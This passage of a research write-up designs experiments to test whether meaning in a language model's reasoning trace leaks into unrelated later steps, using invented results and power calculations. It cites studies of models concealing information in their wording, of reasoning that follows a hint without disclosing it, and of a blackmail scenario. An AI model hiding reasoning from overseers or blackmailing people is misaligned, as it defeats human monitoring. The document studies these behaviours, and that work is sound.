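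Deletion has another drawback for studying leakage: it removes a step's words, meaning and length together. Blocking attention to the step has a similar problem, because it makes both the words and the meaning unavailable. The table compares the four interventions, using the honey jars as an example.

| Intervention | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the beekeeper with a plumber | Whether honey depends on her trade | The model may ignore a sentence it wouldn't have written |
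| Resample the first step | The same, using the model's own sentences | Beekeepers may be rare, and the sentences may differ in other ways |
| Delete the first step | Whether the later step can do without it | Words, meaning and length all change, and the content may return |
| Block attention to the first step | Whether the later step draws on it directly | Effects that pass through other steps don't show, and the model is in a state it never met in training |

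Replacement and resampling are the best ways to test for leakage because they can change the subject of a step while keeping most of the rest. Deletion and blocking are better for checking in advance that the model can complete the later step correctly without the earlier one.

Moving part of a reasoning trace to a new prompt separates the trace's influence from the original prompt's. Macar and colleagues gave an R1-Distill model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the opening sentences to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. Part of this rise was expected because they had chosen traces that led to that answer. A good control would be traces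 that reached the same wrong answer without any hint. To test for leakage, we could mention a beekeeper in the prompt but not in the trace, then move the trace to a prompt without her. Any mention of honey in the continuation would then come from the moved text or the model's ordinary habits, and a control trace would show how much comes from habit.

### Why a paraphrase tests wording against content

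Paraphrasing a step changes its words but keeps its meaning. The original wording probably caused the step's effect if the effect disappears after paraphrasing, and didn't cause it if the effect remains.

Lanham and colleagues reworded reasoning traces to test whether a model hides useful information from human readers in its choice of words or punctuation. The model that did the rewording couldn't see the question, so it couldn't add the answer. They also reworded only the beginning of each trace before letting the original model continue, because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy held up, which suggests that the benefit of the reasoning came from its content.

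We can't detect leakage by measuring accuracy, but we can apply the same logic by counting themes. We could replace "she is a beekeeper" with "she runs an apiary" and see whether honey appears as often in the second task. If it does, the word "beekeeper" isn't responsible.

The paraphrase keeps the meaning the same, so it can't show that meaning makes a difference. We also need the reverse test, which keeps the words and changes the meaning. A paraphrase can also change the tone, and von Recum and colleagues found that a change in tone is enough to alter the steps that follow.

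### A design that varies words and meaning

The following hypothetical experiment combines these methods, and all its results are invented. It uses the two tasks from the beekeeper example, but the prompt now asks for an odd-number example with everyday objects, because a theme could not appear in an answer made only of numbers. The wage task always comes first, so any influence runs in one direction and over a similar distance in every trace.

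We prefill the first sentence of the trace in one of four versions. The concept is beekeeping, and the words that belong to it are "bees" and "combs". Each version has eight words, and the same wage calculation follows it.

| Version | First sentence | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "Say she mends pipes and fits new taps." | 50% |
| Words only | "Say she judges spelling bees and sells combs." | 58% |
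| Meaning only | "Say she runs an apiary and tends hives." | 66% |
| Both | "Say she tends bees and scrapes out combs." | 75% |

The sentence about pipes is the neutral control. Two more versions scramble two of the sentences above into "Combs she and say bees out tends scrapes" and "Taps she and say pipes new mends fits." They contain exactly the same words as the originals but no longer make a statement. Both are equally odd to read, so comparing them shows the effect of the individual words without a sentence to connect them.

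The model then writes the rest of the trace, and we keep only the part about odd numbers. Before anyone scores it, we blank out every content word that occurred earlier in the trace, along with close variants, such as "beekeeper" if "bee" occurred. This removes plain repetition. It may also remove some real leakage, for example if the model brought up honey while finishing the wage task, but it's better to remove too much than too little. The number of blanks could reveal the answer, so we should make it the same in both texts being compared, blanking a few extra words in one if necessary.

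The test is a two-alternative forced choice, as in the secret-word stories. A reader sees two passages about odd numbers, one from the version we are testing and one from a neutral trace, and says which goes better with beekeeping. The readers don't know how the first sentences differed, and the passages appear in random order. For the "neither" version, both passages come from neutral traces, so readers should pick the tested version's passage close to 50% of the time. If they don't, something is wrong with the procedure.

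### What the invented results would mean

We get the average effect of meaning by comparing versions that have the same words status but differ in meaning:

meaning = [(66 − 50) + (75 − 58)] / 2 = 16.5 points

The effect of words works the same way:

words = [(58 − 50) + (75 − 66)] / 2 = 8.5 points

The interaction tells us whether meaning matters more when the concept's words are also there:

interaction = (75 − 58) − (66 − 50) = 1 point

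An interaction this small means the two effects roughly add up. The 16.5 points would be good evidence of leakage between steps, because the odd-number task doesn't need the worker's trade, the prompt is identical in every version, and the readers can't see any reused words.

The 8.5 points are harder to classify. They can't come from repeating "bees", because that word is blanked out. But "spelling bees" might still lead the model to write about honey, much as "cold feet" led GPT-4o to write about a hurt ankle. That would be an association with the word's usual sense rather than the sense used in the sentence. If the scrambled sentence about bees were as easy to detect as the intact one, the meanings of single words would be enough to explain the effect.

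One weakness of inserting text is that the model would hardly ever choose to write about a spelling bee judge, let alone write a scrambled sentence. The results with inserted sentences in the blackmail scenario suggest that such text may influence the model less than its own text does. We can check the effect of meaning separately by letting the model write the first step many times and comparing the traces in which it chooses a beekeeper with those in which it chooses something else.

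### How many traces are enough?

The unit to count is the trace. Ten mentions of honey in one trace are one piece of evidence, and so are the verdicts of five readers on the same pair. Each trace should also appear in only one pair, which avoids the problem of the 15 stories that produced 420 overlapping trials. With n independent pairs for each of the four versions, the standard error of either average effect is

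SE = ½ √(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

where the sum runs over the four detection rates, written as proportions. With 100 pairs per version, the standard error is about 4.8 points. The effect of meaning would then be more than three standard errors from zero, but the effect of words would be less than two, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 400 pairs per version, or 3,200 traces in all, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and both effects are clear. The interaction has twice that standard error, so even then an interaction of 1 point would be indistinguishable from none.

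All 3,200 traces would still concern a single concept, and beekeeping may be unusually easy to spot. To generalize about leakage, we could use 50 concepts, with 8 pairs per version for each. We would calculate the effects separately for each concept and base the standard error on how much they vary across concepts.

### Which results would count against leakage?

The clearest negative result would be a near-zero effect of meaning with a narrow margin of error. Suppose the rates were 50% with neither the words nor the meaning, 58% with the words only, 50% with the meaning only and 58% with both. The apiary would then make no difference, and whatever the readers picked up would depend on the words "bees" and "combs". For these tasks and this model, that would refute the claim that a step's meaning leaks without its words.

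A null result is only convincing if the test could have detected an effect. We can check this by changing the user's second request to ask for an example from the worker's trade. Mentioning honey would then be legitimate use, and readers should identify the beekeeping traces almost every time. If they succeed only 55% of the time, there is a problem with the readers or the blanked-out texts, and a score of 50% in the main experiment would be only weak evidence against leakage. We would also have to check that opposite effects for different concepts aren't cancelling out, as they may have done in GPT-5.4's stories.

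Even a positive result might not show leakage. Readers might not be responding to the theme, which the violin check suggested for the koala answers could test. If they chose the beekeeping passages just as often when asked about violins, the theme would not explain their choices. The effect might also come almost entirely from traces that openly continue the story, with a line such as "Let's stay with our worker and count what she sells." That influence would be hard to call undue, as with the teacher's lesson about bees.
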